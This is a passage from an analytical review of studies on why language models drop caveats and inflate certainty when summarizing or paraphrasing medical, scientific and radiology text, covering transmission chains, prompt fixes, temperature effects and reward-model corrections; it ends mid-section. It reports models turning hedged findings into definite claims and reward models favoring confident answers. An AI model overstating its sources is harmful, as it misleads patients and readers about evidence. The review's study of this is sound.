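The models closely matched the human authors on general science. Nearly all of the net increase in broad claims came from medicine, where three of the four models replaced the journals' cautious style with one closer to that of *Nature* or *Science*. The newer LLaMA 3.3 generalized claims in 89 of its 100 medical summaries.

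Random rewording wouldn't produce this pattern. GPT-4 Turbo raised the medical count from 20 to 50. Switching texts at random from one style to the other would do that only if half of them were switched. Switching half of the general-science texts at random would reduce their count from 88 to 50, but it rose to 91.

The split fits the convention explanation well. Models seem to have a default way of reporting science, which causes visible errors mainly where a field's reporting style differs from it. But Claude 2 followed each field's own style, so a model doesn't have to impose the default. The split can't show where the default came from. Models could have learned it directly from general science writing, or preference training could have selected it from the many styles the base model had learned.

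### Journalists and models on the same findings

Belem and colleagues had models rewrite findings as news that journalists had already covered, so they could also run their judge on the journalists' sentences. By the judge's ratings, certainty changed in 23.9% of the human versions and 44.3% to 75.3% of the models' rewrites. If models were only reproducing average science journalism, these rates should have been similar.

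Belem and colleagues describe this as a rough check on magnitude, and there are good reasons to treat it as only that. The models saw one finding and had one sentence to summarize it. The journalists weren't following the same prompt. They could read the whole paper or interview its authors, and they were writing a sentence for an article that could include the caveat in the next paragraph.

The way the pairs were selected probably also favors the journalists. Earlier annotators had rated how closely each news sentence matched its finding, and Belem and colleagues kept only pairs that scored at least 4 out of 5, which may have excluded news sentences that strayed far from the finding. They did not filter the models' rewrites this way.

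The 23.9% figure also combines inflated and deflated certainty, which Belem and colleagues don't report separately for human writers. If nearly all of the journalists' changes were inflation, they would have inflated certainty about as often as GPT-5.4-nano (23.2%) and more often than GPT-5.4 (15.1%). The comparison therefore shows that journalists changed certainty less often than models, but not that they inflated it less often than every model.

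The gap may also depend on the judge. Belem and colleagues compared the judge's ratings with people's only on pairs that included a model's rewrite, so its accuracy on published news is unknown. Their second evaluator, the classifier trained on human ratings, found changes in only 27% to 42% of the models' news rewrites. They give no classifier figure for the journalists.

### Science, radiology and what a model believes

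If convention causes caveats to be lost, the amount lost should vary by field, and it does. In the single-sentence tasks, every model changed the certainty of science findings more often than that of radiology sentences. In whole documents, the models changed 15% to 25% of claims in academic abstracts but only 2% to 5% of sentences in X-ray reports. Radiology had the lower rates even though its sources contained about three times as many uncertainty markers per hundred words.

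A model that has learned radiologists' standard phrases for doubt may be more likely to keep them. Belem and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the content may also matter. A scientific finding is a general claim, so the model may have seen similar claims in training and may reproduce their wording. An X-ray report describes one patient the model has never encountered, so it has no stock sentence to substitute.

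The tasks also differed in simpler ways. For single sentences, only the science paraphrasing prompt banned copying the source's phrases. The ban can't explain the gap in whole documents, where the radiology paraphrasing prompt had it and the academic prompts didn't. Many radiology sentences are also plain observations, such as "The right lung is clear", which leave little to strengthen or weaken.

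In radiology, four of the five models changed a sentence's certainty less when simplifying it for a patient than when paraphrasing it. This also counts against a simple version of the convention explanation. If writing for ordinary readers calls for blunter prose, simplification should have changed certainty more. However, the simplification prompt included an instruction to preserve all the clinical information, which may have outweighed any habit of writing bluntly.

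Belem and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.1 between a model's agreement with a science finding and the change in certainty. This is evidence against one explanation for why familiar claims might be the ones that change, which is that the model adjusts each text toward claims it already agrees with.

They used Kendall's measure, which compares findings two at a time. Excluding ties, the finding that the model supported more strongly had the larger rise in certainty in only about 45% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

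The test assumes that the models' stated beliefs reasonably reflect their actual ones, and it doesn't rule out the possibility that models repeat familiar wording. A model trained on many sentences beginning "Researchers have discovered that" could use the phrase as readily for claims it doubts as for claims it accepts.

### What people choose when asked

The preference explanation assumes that people favor unhedged wording, and one survey partly tests this assumption. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. They also asked ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 the same questions in 50 separate chats each.

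For one question, people and chatbots chose the best way to report a statistically significant result with a medium effect. Among people, 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and the share was similar at every level of expertise. Only 6% chose the unqualified "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified version 52% of the time, on the grounds that it was confident and easy for non-experts to use. Like most of the people, DeepSeek usually chose "This study suggests" (56% of its answers).

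So a model can prefer wording that very few people say they want, which counts against the idea that raters consciously dislike hedges. But when participants in the same survey rated individual findings on five-point scales, without comparing versions, they scored hedged findings slightly lower than bare ones for credibility (by 0.14 points) and impact (by 0.07). These averages include the models' answers and cover claims with "might", which many people found too vague. Even so, they show how a small bias against hedges could enter preference data, because raters usually judge whole answers, as in this second task, and aren't asked which verb is the most responsible.

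The survey also bears on the convention explanation. Scientists often write generic claims without qualifiers, even when their samples are small or unrepresentative, but most respondents with advanced training chose more careful wording. A base model learns from what people publish, so it could pick up this habit even though the writers wouldn't defend it.

### Which humans, and what happened afterward

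How models compare with people depends on which people the researcher picks. *Journal Watch* authors are specialists writing for other specialists. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that press officers and marketing staff have stronger reasons to exaggerate and might well generalize more. A base model is trained on text from all of these groups, along with many student essays and blog posts. If its default is an average of these writers, its summaries will look careless beside an expert's even if preference training has changed nothing.

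Better human data would help answer part of this question. Belem and colleagues propose giving people and models the same findings and instructions, and adding a fixed word limit would make that a proper test of compression. Press officers could do the task alongside physicians. If the press officers dropped as many caveats as the models, convention would be enough to explain the result.

If models dropped more caveats than any group of people, the cause would still be unclear, because post-training can amplify a habit that a model copied from people. Suppose a base model has learned from science news to strengthen 24% of findings, raters prefer the stronger version 53% of the time, and β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is 0.1. Training to the optimum would then multiply the odds of the stronger version by 3.3, and the model would strengthen 51% of findings.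 The model would have learned the habit from journalists, and training on raters' preferences would have roughly doubled its rate, but comparing the finished model with journalists would measure only the combined effect.

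## Does repeated rewriting push a text toward certainty or toward a middle level?

A tendency that barely shows in one rewrite can become obvious when a model rewrites its own output many times. Researchers call this a transmission chain, and psychologists have run such chains with people since 1932. Over a chain, a preference for assertive wording should keep raising certainty, whereas a pull toward the genre's usual tone should make tentative texts more certain and very certain texts less so.

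### A simple model of repeated rewriting

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which several models rewrote 20 human-written texts in chains of 50 rewrites. The experiment tracked toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, but not certainty. Texts with very different starting values could drift toward the same value, which the paper calls an attractor. This effect was stronger when the instructions were open-ended than when the model had to rephrase a text without changing its meaning.

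A simple formula for this kind of pull, applied to the certainty *c* of a text after *t* rewrites, is

*c*(*t* + 1) = *c*(*t*) + *k*(*c*\* − *c*(*t*)).

Here *c*\* is the level at which the text comes to rest, and *k* is the fraction of the remaining distance that each rewrite covers. Applying the formula repeatedly gives

*c*(*t*) = *c*\* + (1 − *k*)^*t* × (*c*(0) − *c*\*).

The table uses a scale from 0 to 10, with *k* set to 0.3. The resting point is 4.4 for one pair of texts and 10, the most assertive level, for the other.

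| Resting point | Start | After 1 rewrite | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| 4.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 8.0 | 8.6 | 9.5 | 9.9 |

A hedged text becomes more certain whether repeated rewriting pushes texts toward certainty or toward a middle level. An experimenter would need to rewrite an overconfident text as well to tell which is happening.

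The formula also suggests why summarizing a summary is risky. If a model goes back to the source each time, the text moves only one step from its starting point. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) reports a similar result for six models that left notes for their successors. Most of the loss came from summarizing earlier summaries, and that loss disappeared when the models wrote each summary from the original record. But the study graded the notes on facts about artificial worlds, so it doesn't show whether hedges behave the same way.

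### One news article, relayed 100 times

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran much longer chains with only Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. In their first experiment, they gave the model an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and told it to share "the important parts" with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model then received only that message, with the same prompt, and so on for 100 relays. They repeated the whole chain 100 times.

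Of the 26 details tracked from the article, about nine survived on average, and most of the losses came in the first 20 relays. The text shrank to about 50 words.

| Kind of detail | Example | Relays until half were gone |
|---|---|---|
| Places, organizations, sums of money, quantities | "$4.7 million" | More than 100 |
| Votes, dates, people | "6-3" | 7 to 57 |
| Percentages, quotes, durations | "62%" | 1 to 3 |
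| Hedges and claims | "likely to increase" | 1 |

A preference for assertive prose would explain why models drop "likely", but not why they drop "62% of residents support the renovation", which is already assertive. The library director's claim that the investment was "a turning point" is assertive too, and quotes also disappeared quickly. Compression can explain all of these losses if the model gives survey results, quotes and hedges a low priority. Length alone doesn't set that priority, since "62%" is no longer than "$4.7 million".

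At every step in the chains, the model also received a request for the important parts, which gave it a reason to shorten the text by leaving things out. This experiment therefore can't show what happens to hedges when the text stays the same length.

Its evidence about hedges is also thin, because only two of the 26 details were hedges. One was "acknowledged concerns", which describes what the mayor said about other city projects and expresses little doubt.

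The other hedge came from Robert Tran, a councilman who voted against the plan and argued that its budget was "likely to increase". Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that a chain may turn this into an unqualified statement, but they don't report how often that happened. The one relayed version they print replaces Tran's phrase with two other hedges, "a high probability of schedule delays" and "potential budget overruns of up to 40%".

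The more serious loss in that version is the attribution to Tran, an opponent whose prediction now appears as the article's own assessment. The 40% figure has also changed meaning. In the original, it described an earlier parks project that went over budget. The printed version still includes "62%", so individual chains can differ from the average across many chains, which shows a rapid loss of percentages.

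Whether a detail survives may also depend on what else is in the text. In another experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara relayed arguments about housing and about controversial campus speakers, either one at a time or four together. An environmental argument for denser housing kept 34% of its key terms when relayed alone, but 14% when relayed with three others. On average, the less persuasive arguments lost 15 percentage points from sharing a text and the more persuasive ones lost 3, although that difference could be due to chance. The compression explanation predicts this kind of competition. A hedge might likewise be lost more often in an article full of names and figures, but nobody appears to have tested the same hedge in crowded and uncrowded texts.

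### Ten texts that ended near the same level

To study certainty directly, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten texts of about 55 to 60 words on artificial sweeteners and weight. The texts ranged from one that called any connection between the two "merely hypothetical" to one that called the benefits "mathematical fact". Each text went through 100 chains of 100 relays, and the researchers scored its assertiveness from 0 to 10 after every tenth relay.

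All ten texts ended near 4.4. The four hedged texts started between 2.4 and 4.1 and rose by 0.51 to 1.78 points. The five assertive texts started between 5.8 and 7.2 and fell by 1.29 to 2.60 points. The gap between the highest and lowest averages shrank from 4.81 points to 0.60.

Ghafouri and Ferrara note that the most assertive texts moved further than the most hedged ones, and they infer that the model penalizes overclaiming more heavily. But the highest score started 2.8 points above 4.4 and the lowest started 2.0 points below it, so the formula would produce this difference with the same *k* for every text and no extra penalty.

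The more assertive half of the texts finished at 4.54 and the more hedged half at 4.29. If *k* were 0.3, 100 rewrites would have erased any trace of the starting level. A *k* of about 0.025 would leave a gap of this size, but the change would then be slow, and Ghafouri and Ferrara describe rapid early change followed by stability across their experiments. More likely, each text had a slightly different resting point. The texts were supposed to contain the same facts, yet one suggested that people's preferences "might simply shift elsewhere", while another claimed that sweeteners had eliminated the need for sugar.

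The missing data on length is a bigger gap in the evidence. The sources were about equally long, but Ghafouri and Ferrara don't report word counts for the later versions, although they do for the news article. The two relayed examples they print suggest that length changed a great deal, with a hedged text shrinking from 58 words to 47 and an assertive one from 54 to 18.

In the short version of the assertive text, sweeteners "are used as sugar substitutes" to help people reduce calories and manage their weight. The words "undeniably", "absolutely" and "irrefutable" are gone, and no hedge has replaced them. Emphatic words are as easy to cut as hedges, so compression could make an overconfident text milder. If models cut both, texts from either end of the scale would move toward plain statements, and the 4.4 might be roughly the score of a plain sentence about sweeteners.

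However, after 100 relays the hedged example still contains "suggests", "may not" and "typically", and it calls the overall effect on weight "inconclusive". Compression alone could have removed those words at any relay. They may have survived because doubt was the main subject of the text, whereas the hedges in the library article were minor details.

A text can also score as moderately certain overall when individual claims have become more certain. The hedged source says it is "speculative" that sweeteners meaningfully affect calorie intake. The relayed version says they "do reduce your initial calorie intake", and adds that people typically make up the difference later in the day. The text as a whole still sounds cautious, but the claim about initial intake has lost its hedge.

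### Can the preference explanation produce a middle level?

The drop in certainty in the assertive texts fits a preference for a moderate tone, neither hesitant nor boastful, better than a preference for maximum confidence. If preference training had taught Gemini that more certainty is always better, those texts should have stayed as certain as they were or become more so. The reward model that Zhou's team examined had a similar bias, scoring plain answers above both hedged and emphatic ones.

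A preference for more certainty could still be part of the cause if something else pulls the text back. Suppose that training adds a constant push of *b* points to every rewrite:

*c*(*t* + 1) = *c*(*t*) + *k*(*c*\* − *c*(*t*)) + *b*.

The text now settles where the push and the pull cancel out, at *c*\* + *b*/*k*. If a base model would settle at 3.5 and *k* is 0.3, a push of only 0.27 points per rewrite moves the resting point to 4.4. A text that starts above 4.4 would still become milder, even though training made every rewrite slightly surer than it would otherwise have been. Training's effect at the end of the chain is more than three times its effect on one rewrite, so chains are a sensitive way to look for small biases.

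Researchers could test whether post-training contributes to the drift by running the same rewriting chains with a base model and its post-trained version. Perez and colleagues found that fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) can move an attractor and change its strength, so the comparison could show a difference. Ghafouri and Ferrara used one post-trained model, so they can't separate what it learned in pretraining from what it learned in post-training.

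The convention explanation predicts movement in both directions, even without any influence from raters' preferences. But the experiment covered only sweeteners. Popular writing about them tends to be cautious because the evidence on weight is mixed, so 4.4 might reflect the usual tone for that subject. Chains about a settled question, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer, would help show whether the resting point changes with the topic. If it stayed near 4.4, that would suggest Gemini uses the same tone regardless of topic.

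In another of Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiments, the text changed in ways that compression can't easily explain. The source described three perspectives on data privacy with phrases such as "some observers suggest". After 100 relays, fewer than one of the three perspectives survived on average. Words that signal balance or trade-offs fell from 3.39 to 1.24 per hundred words, while directive language such as "ensure" and "prioritize" rose from 1.13 to 3.08. The texts also gained about one numbered or bulleted list each, although the source had none. Removing low-priority material wouldn't add lists and advice. They look more like a style the model learned, either from business writing or from raters who liked organized answers.

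At the end of each chain, a final copy of the model rewrote the message for a human reader. In chains that began with an anxious social media post, 96% of the messages still read as anxious after 100 relays, but only 27% did after the final rewrite, and most of the rest had become hopeful. Ghafouri and Ferrara suspect that a request to write for a person activates habits from training for helpfulness. The final rewrite had little effect on expressed certainty, which is mild evidence against the idea that models sound sure because training has taught them to satisfy human readers. The evidence is only mild because a chatbot may treat every message as if a person will read it.

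### Five paraphrases of one sentence

Belem and colleagues also tested repeated rewriting with five models, using a task that called for less change. Each model paraphrased a single sentence, then paraphrased its own paraphrase, up to five times. The judge compared every version with the original.

For science findings, the shares of inflated and deflated sentences both rose sharply with the first paraphrase and then leveled off. For radiology sentences, inflation kept growing, by 13 to 20 percentage points between the first and fifth paraphrases, depending on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, had inflated 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Deflation hardly changed, and it stayed below 15% for every model except Llama.

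Some radiology hedges weakened one step at a time. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". In another, a cloudy area that "could represent an early pneumonia" became pneumonia-like changes that "are suggested by" the image and later "evidenced by" it. A reader comparing only neighboring versions might not object to any single change.

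The science results are less stable than the word "plateau" suggests. The rates measure how many sentences sounded surer than the source, so they don't rise when one of those sentences becomes even surer. When Belem and colleagues compared the judge's full ratings after one and five rewrites, the ratings had shifted toward greater certainty in every task, including science paraphrasing. Certainty may therefore have kept rising in findings that the models had already overstated.

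The radiology chains also don't fit the idea that all texts settle at the same middle level. Sentences that became surer than the source rarely went back, while those that became less sure often became surer later. If all texts settled at 4.4 on Ghafouri and Ferrara's scale, plain statements such as "The right lung is clear" should have steadily gained hedges, but deflation didn't grow. Radiology texts may settle at a higher level, or plain statements may be stable because they contain neither hedges nor emphasis for the model to remove.

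Belem and colleagues report a count that could help explain why the two fields differ, though they present it only as a description. The radiology texts had 4.84 uncertainty markers per hundred words and the science findings had 1.54, so repeated rewriting had more doubt to remove from the radiology texts. But the radiology sentences were much shorter. The reports they came from averaged about 11 words per sentence, so a typical sentence would have about 0.5 markers, compared with about 0.45 in a 29-word science finding. That difference is small, but half of the radiology sentences were chosen because they expressed doubt, so the markers are concentrated in those sentences.

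The ban on copying phrases, which applied to the science paraphrases but not the radiology ones, may also matter. It forces a model to replace hedges immediately, so most of the change could happen in the first paraphrase. But the ban also applied to every later paraphrase, so it doesn't explain why the rates then leveled off. A simple test would be to run the radiology chains with the ban or the science chains without it.

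Both kinds of text may also move toward a resting point, but at different speeds. With a *k* of 0.5, a text covers half the distance in one rewrite and 97% in five, so it would seem to level off almost at once. With a *k* of 0.1, it covers only 10% and 41%, and would still be rising when the experiment stopped. Scientific findings might move faster because models are familiar with scientific claims, but nobody has tested this either. Longer radiology chains would show whether inflation levels off. Ghafouri and Ferrara's data can't show this because they first scored certainty after ten relays.

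### When people pass on a claim

People also lose information about certainty when they relay a message, and in one large experiment they lost it in both directions. In *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025) played participants a one-minute economic forecast and paid them to pass it on accurately in a voice message. Some forecasts predicted a rise and others a fall. Separately, the researchers made each forecast sound reliable or unreliable, for example by adding words that expressed certainty or doubt. Other participants heard either the original or a relayed version and reported what they believed.

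Changing an original forecast from unreliable to reliable raised listeners' beliefs about its reliability by 1.18 standard deviations. After one relay, that difference shrank by about 90%, to 0.12. The difference between forecasts of a rise and a fall shrank by only about a third. Reliable forecasts came to seem less reliable and unreliable ones more reliable, by similar amounts, so the average didn't change. This resembles the movement toward the middle in the sweetener texts, but it took only one relay and occurred among people, who hadn't been through preference training.

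A shortage of time or words doesn't explain the loss. The typical relayed message was half as long as the original, but even among the longest tenth, which were about as long as the original, fewer than 30% mentioned reliability. Participants also said that reliability was as important to pass on as the forecast, and most could report it correctly when asked afterward. But it hadn't come to mind while they were speaking. When the recording screen reminded participants to mention both, the difference in loss between the two disappeared.

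A language model can't forget in the same way, because the text it is rewriting is still in its input. But it learned to write from people who leave out this information. In a collection of everyday British conversations, Graeber and colleagues found that people asking for information almost never asked how reliable it was. A model trained on such exchanges could learn to give the claim without the evidence for it. That would be a form of the convention explanation, with the convention coming from ordinary conversation as well as journalism.

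Studies of longer human chains haven't directly answered the question about certainty. In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019), crowdworkers made summaries of medical abstracts progressively shorter, and the researchers used control summaries to separate the effect of the length limit from the distortion that built up along the chain. The conclusion, the part most readers rely on, was distorted most. Summaries that copied sentences from the source distorted meaning less than those written in new words. Similarly, rewording seemed to do more damage than shortening in the Japanese medical transcripts.

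Acharjee, Aich and colleagues (2025), in *Who Remembers What?*, built 700 five-step chains with only people, only models or both. When a model refined a summary that a person had written, the result tended to preserve the meaning well. Their measures cover changes in meaning, factual content and invented information, but don't directly compare how sure each version sounds, so a chain could do well on them and still turn "could" into "is". Belem and colleagues recommend running human chains with the same paraphrasing task, which would show whether people's radiology paraphrases also become surer with each step.

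### How readers rated the relayed texts

Ghafouri and Ferrara also asked people to read some of the originals and some of the relayed versions, with about 200 participants for each kind of content. In the sweetener experiment, participants read one hedged text and one assertive text and rated several statements from 1 to 7.

| Statement | Hedged, original | Hedged, relayed | Assertive, original | Assertive, relayed |
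|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author is credible | 3.78 | 4.42 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| The text is convincing | 3.28 | 4.32 | 3.62 | 4.15 |
| The author's confidence is appropriate | 3.72 | 4.74 | 3.65 | 4.41 |
| I would consider using sweeteners | 2.93 | 2.53 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Readers rated both relayed texts as more credible and more appropriately confident. Ghafouri and Ferrara also describe the relayed texts as seeming more polished, although they didn't ask readers about polish. The higher ratings didn't make readers more willing to use sweeteners.

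If raters in preference training react the same way, they would reward a moderate tone over both heavy hedging and overclaiming. The trained model would then soften boasts as well as remove hedges, as Gemini did.

The ratings don't isolate the effect of tone, however, because the relayed texts were also shorter and their claims had changed. The originals were also unusually awkward, with phrases ranging from "perhaps theoretically possible" to "beyond question", so readers may have welcomed any normal paragraph. Readers didn't always prefer a relayed text, either. Those who saw the short version of the library article felt less well informed than those who read the original. They scored 42% on four factual questions, compared with 81% for the original's readers, and only 1% of them could say who had called the timeline unrealistic.

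The comparison most relevant to lost caveats is much narrower than the one these readers made. "The drug may reduce pain" and "The drug reduces pain" are both moderate sentences, without a string of hedges or any boasts, so a preference for a middle level over the extremes doesn't show which one a rater would choose.

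## Which fixes work, and what do they show about the cause?

Trying a fix for lost caveats also tests why the model dropped them. If a model drops "may" because the length limit leaves no room for it, a higher limit should bring it back. So should a separate field for caveats, where they don't compete with the findings for space. An instruction to keep "may" should do little at the same length, since the model could follow it only by cutting something else. If the model has room but gives hedges a low priority, the instruction should help and a higher length limit should make little difference.

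If instructing a model to "keep every hedge" works, the preference and convention explanations both remain possible, because the instruction would counteract either a habit learned from raters or one learned from newspapers. Changing the rewards comes closer to testing the preference explanation, although a new reward could also suppress a habit copied from human writing.

### Asking the model to keep hedges

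Belem and colleagues added three instructions, one after another, to their two science prompts: "Preserve semantics of the original text", "Do not hallucinate" and "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". The output still had to be one sentence. The table shows averages over five models, with deflation calculated by subtraction.

| Prompt | Paraphrases with changed certainty | Inflated | Deflated | News rewrites with changed certainty |
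|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.6% | 26.7% | 23.9% | 64.3% |
| With all three instructions | 40.1% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 41.9% |

Only the certainty instruction removed the tilt toward inflation. With just the other two instructions, the models still inflated 24.6% of paraphrases. In news rewriting, they inflated 39.7% of sentences without the instructions. With all three, inflation made up about half of the remaining changes or less, so they inflated at most about 21% of sentences. More than four fifths of the improvement in news rewriting therefore came from fewer inflated sentences.

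The tilt toward certainty and the remaining errors may have different causes. The tilt behaves like a default that one sentence in the prompt can override. The remaining errors overstate and understate the source's certainty about equally often, as would happen if the models matched it imprecisely but without bias. The ban on copying phrases makes matching harder in the paraphrasing task, but the news prompt had no such ban and ended with a similar error rate.

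Some of the remaining errors probably come from the judge. In the early test with 100 equally certain pairs, it rated 13 as different. If the final judge has the same false positive rate and catches every real change, the real rate *x* satisfies *x* + 0.13(1 − *x*) = 0.40, so about 31% of paraphrases changed certainty.

Belem and colleagues conclude that prompting rebalances errors more than it prevents them. That describes paraphrasing fairly well but understates the improvement for news, where about a third of the changes disappeared. Even when the errors balance on average, someone reading a single rewrite can still find a result that sounds too weak or too strong.

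The length rules didn't change, so lack of space alone doesn't easily explain the improvement. But keeping hedges could have made the sentences longer, and the researchers don't report sentence length under the added instructions.

### A clinical prompt that also asked for detail

Du and colleagues reran their clinical tasks with what they call a guarded prompt, which included the sentence "Do not convert uncertain or hedged statements into definite statements". Each cell in the table shows the result with the ordinary prompt, then with the guarded one. The last two columns are percentages of the retained findings.

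| Model and task | Findings retained | Same level of certainty | Made definite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, summary | 55.3% → 67.8% | 43.3% → 62.5% | 41.9% → 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, summary | 50.0% → 62.5% | 45.6% → 62.5% | 38.1% → 23.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, summary | 53.4% → 59.2% | 44.4% → 56.2% | 37.9% → 29.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, revision | 32.8% → 36.6% | 33.6% → 43.4% | 45.0% → 40.1% |
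| Gemini 2.5 Flash, revision | 46.5% → 48.4% | 39.0% → 46.1% | 42.7% → 37.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, revision | 48.1% → 50.6% | 37.8% → 47.7% | 42.8% → 34.4% |

The guarded prompt raised the share of findings that kept their level by 7 to 19 percentage points, to about 63% at best. But it also asked the models to preserve the source's "level of detail", which encourages longer outputs. Without word counts, nobody can separate the effect of the hedging instruction from that of extra length.

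All six rows show more retained findings under the guarded prompt, so the outputs probably did get longer. The rows with the largest gains in retention also have the largest gains in certainty. A straight line fitted to the six pairs of gains implies that certainty would improve by about six points if retention didn't change. Six pairs are too few for a precise estimate, and a model that follows the prompt closely could improve on both measures without one gain causing the other.

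Another useful measure is the number of definite statements as a share of all the cues in the sources. For Claude Haiku's summaries, that share fell from about 23% to 17%, so the improvement came partly from fewer overstated findings and not only from extra findings that kept their hedges. For its patient revisions, the share stayed at about 15%, so the apparent drop from 45% to 40% came entirely from the larger number of findings retained.

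The scoring program may inflate the measured gains. The guarded prompt asks for text close to the original, and a model that switches from "we did not find pneumonia" back to "no pneumonia" would score better even though the meaning is the same.

Summaries improved by 12 to 19 points and revisions by only 7 to 10. The revision prompt still included a request for plain, direct wording, which conflicted with the new sentence about hedges. The convention explanation predicts a smaller improvement under such a conflict. A builder who wants to keep "possible" in letters to patients may need to change the style description as well as add a rule about hedges.

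### Asking for accuracy

A more general request for accuracy can make generalized conclusions more likely. Peters and Chin-Yee tested a prompt containing the words "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing". Averaged over their data, this prompt multiplied the odds of a generalized conclusion by 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). If half of a model's summaries were generalized with the simple prompt, about 66% would be generalized with the accuracy prompt.

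Telling the model to "take a deep breath" and work through the task in steps had no significant overall effect, although this approach had improved other models' results on other tasks. The table shows how many of 100 summaries of medical abstracts contained a generalized conclusion. Twenty of the original abstracts contained one.

| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
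|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

DeepSeek's count nearly doubled, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell close to that of the originals. The average therefore describes no model especially well.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with "ironic rebound" in people, who find it harder to avoid thinking of a pink elephant after someone asks them not to. They stress that nobody has tested this in language models. It is unlikely to be a general explanation, because "Do not hallucinate" and Du's sentence about hedged statements are also prohibitions, and neither produced more overstatement.

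A simpler possibility is that asking for accuracy is different from asking for faithfulness. A summary is accurate if its claims are true, and faithful if it claims no more than the source does. "The drug reduces pain" may be true, so a request to avoid false statements doesn't require a model to write "may reduce pain" or "reduced pain in the trial's patients" instead. A request to keep hedges concerns the source's wording, so a model can follow it without deciding whether the drug works.

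Belem's results fit this distinction, since the bias toward certainty persisted under the two general instructions and disappeared under the one that mentioned certainty. But Peters and Chin-Yee measured scope, so their result can't show how the accuracy prompt affected words like "may". The prompt might also have led to longer summaries, with more sentences where a broad claim could appear.

They recommend that developers add a hidden instruction to report results in the past tense, but they didn't test this. One advantage is that the instruction specifies which feature a model should keep. It would almost certainly improve the score, because their measure depends heavily on tense. It's less clear whether readers would draw narrower conclusions.

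### Making the output less random

The studies disagree about the effect of randomness. A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks a word other than the most probable one, and at temperature 0 it always picks the most probable. In Peters and Chin-Yee's data, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. For example, if 60% of summaries were generalized at 0.7, 26% would be generalized at 0. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend the lower setting for important work.

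Belem and colleagues found the opposite for certainty. Changes in certainty were 9% to 20% more common at temperature 0 than at 1, depending on the model, and Llama 3.3 70B had the largest increase. Du and colleagues ran every model at temperature 0, and about two in five of the retained findings still became definite. They didn't try other settings, so their result shows only that a low temperature doesn't reliably prevent this change.

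The conflict is less strange once it is clear what temperature does. If a model is choosing between a stronger wording with probability *p* and a weaker one with probability 1 − *p*, then at temperature *T* it chooses the stronger one with probability

*p*^(1/*T*) / (*p*^(1/*T*) + (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*)).

| Stronger wording at temperature 1 | At temperature 0.7 | At temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36% | 0% |
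| 60% | 64% | 100% |

Lowering the temperature makes a model choose the wording it is already most likely to produce even more often. This reduces overstatement if the model usually matches the strength of the source's claims, and increases it if the model usually strengthens them.

Temperature 0 may have preserved tense in one experiment and strengthened verbs in the other because the tasks made different words most probable. A summary can reuse the abstract's past-tense verbs, so "reduced" may often be the most probable word. Belem's paraphrasing prompt banned copied phrases, which ruled out the safest choice, and the news prompt made openings such as "Researchers have discovered" likely.

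The scoring could widen the gap, because Peters and Chin-Yee counted a whole summary as generalized if even one sentence was broad. If each sentence had a 10% chance of making a broad claim, about 57% of eight-sentence summaries would count as generalized. At temperature 0, none would if the narrower wording were always more probable. Rare wordings have much less influence in Belem's single sentences.

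Other differences between the studies may also matter. Only 400 of the 4,300 summaries of abstracts were generated at temperature 0, and the two teams tested mostly different models against different baseline temperatures. Running one set of models at 0, 0.7 and 1, and scoring every output for both scope and certainty, would show which of these explanations is right.

Temperature changes neither the length budget nor what the model learned in training, so these results favor neither compression nor preference.

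Randomness can also be useful. Belem and colleagues propose generating several rewrites and using a second model to reject those that change the source's certainty. If 40% of rewrites are faulty and the faults are independent, four candidates would all be faulty about 3% of the time. The real failure rate would be higher, because some sources are probably difficult in every attempt and the checking model also makes mistakes. At temperature 0, the candidates would be nearly identical, leaving little to choose from.

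### Changing what training rewards

If preference training taught models to sound certain, a corrected reward should make them sound less certain when they are likely to be wrong. Leng and colleagues tested two ways to correct reward models' bias toward answers that state high confidence. Both work with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for preference training.

One correction retrains the reward model. The researchers took pairs of responses in which one was clearly better and made two copies of each response, one with a high confidence score attached and one with a low score. They then trained the reward model to minimize

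−log σ(*R*(good, high) − *R*(good, low)) − log σ(*R*(bad, low) − *R*(bad, high)),

where *R* is the reward and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)). Each comparison uses two copies of the same response, so length, topic and style can't explain the difference in reward. The reward model can lower this loss only by rewarding high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones.

The other correction leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. The program removes the confidence statement from an answer, scores the rest, and compares that score *r* with a running average *m* of recent scores. If the model stated a confidence of *s*, on a scale from 0 to 1, the final reward is

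*r* + 2(*r* − *m*)(*s* − 0.5).

With a running average of 1, the formula gives these rewards.

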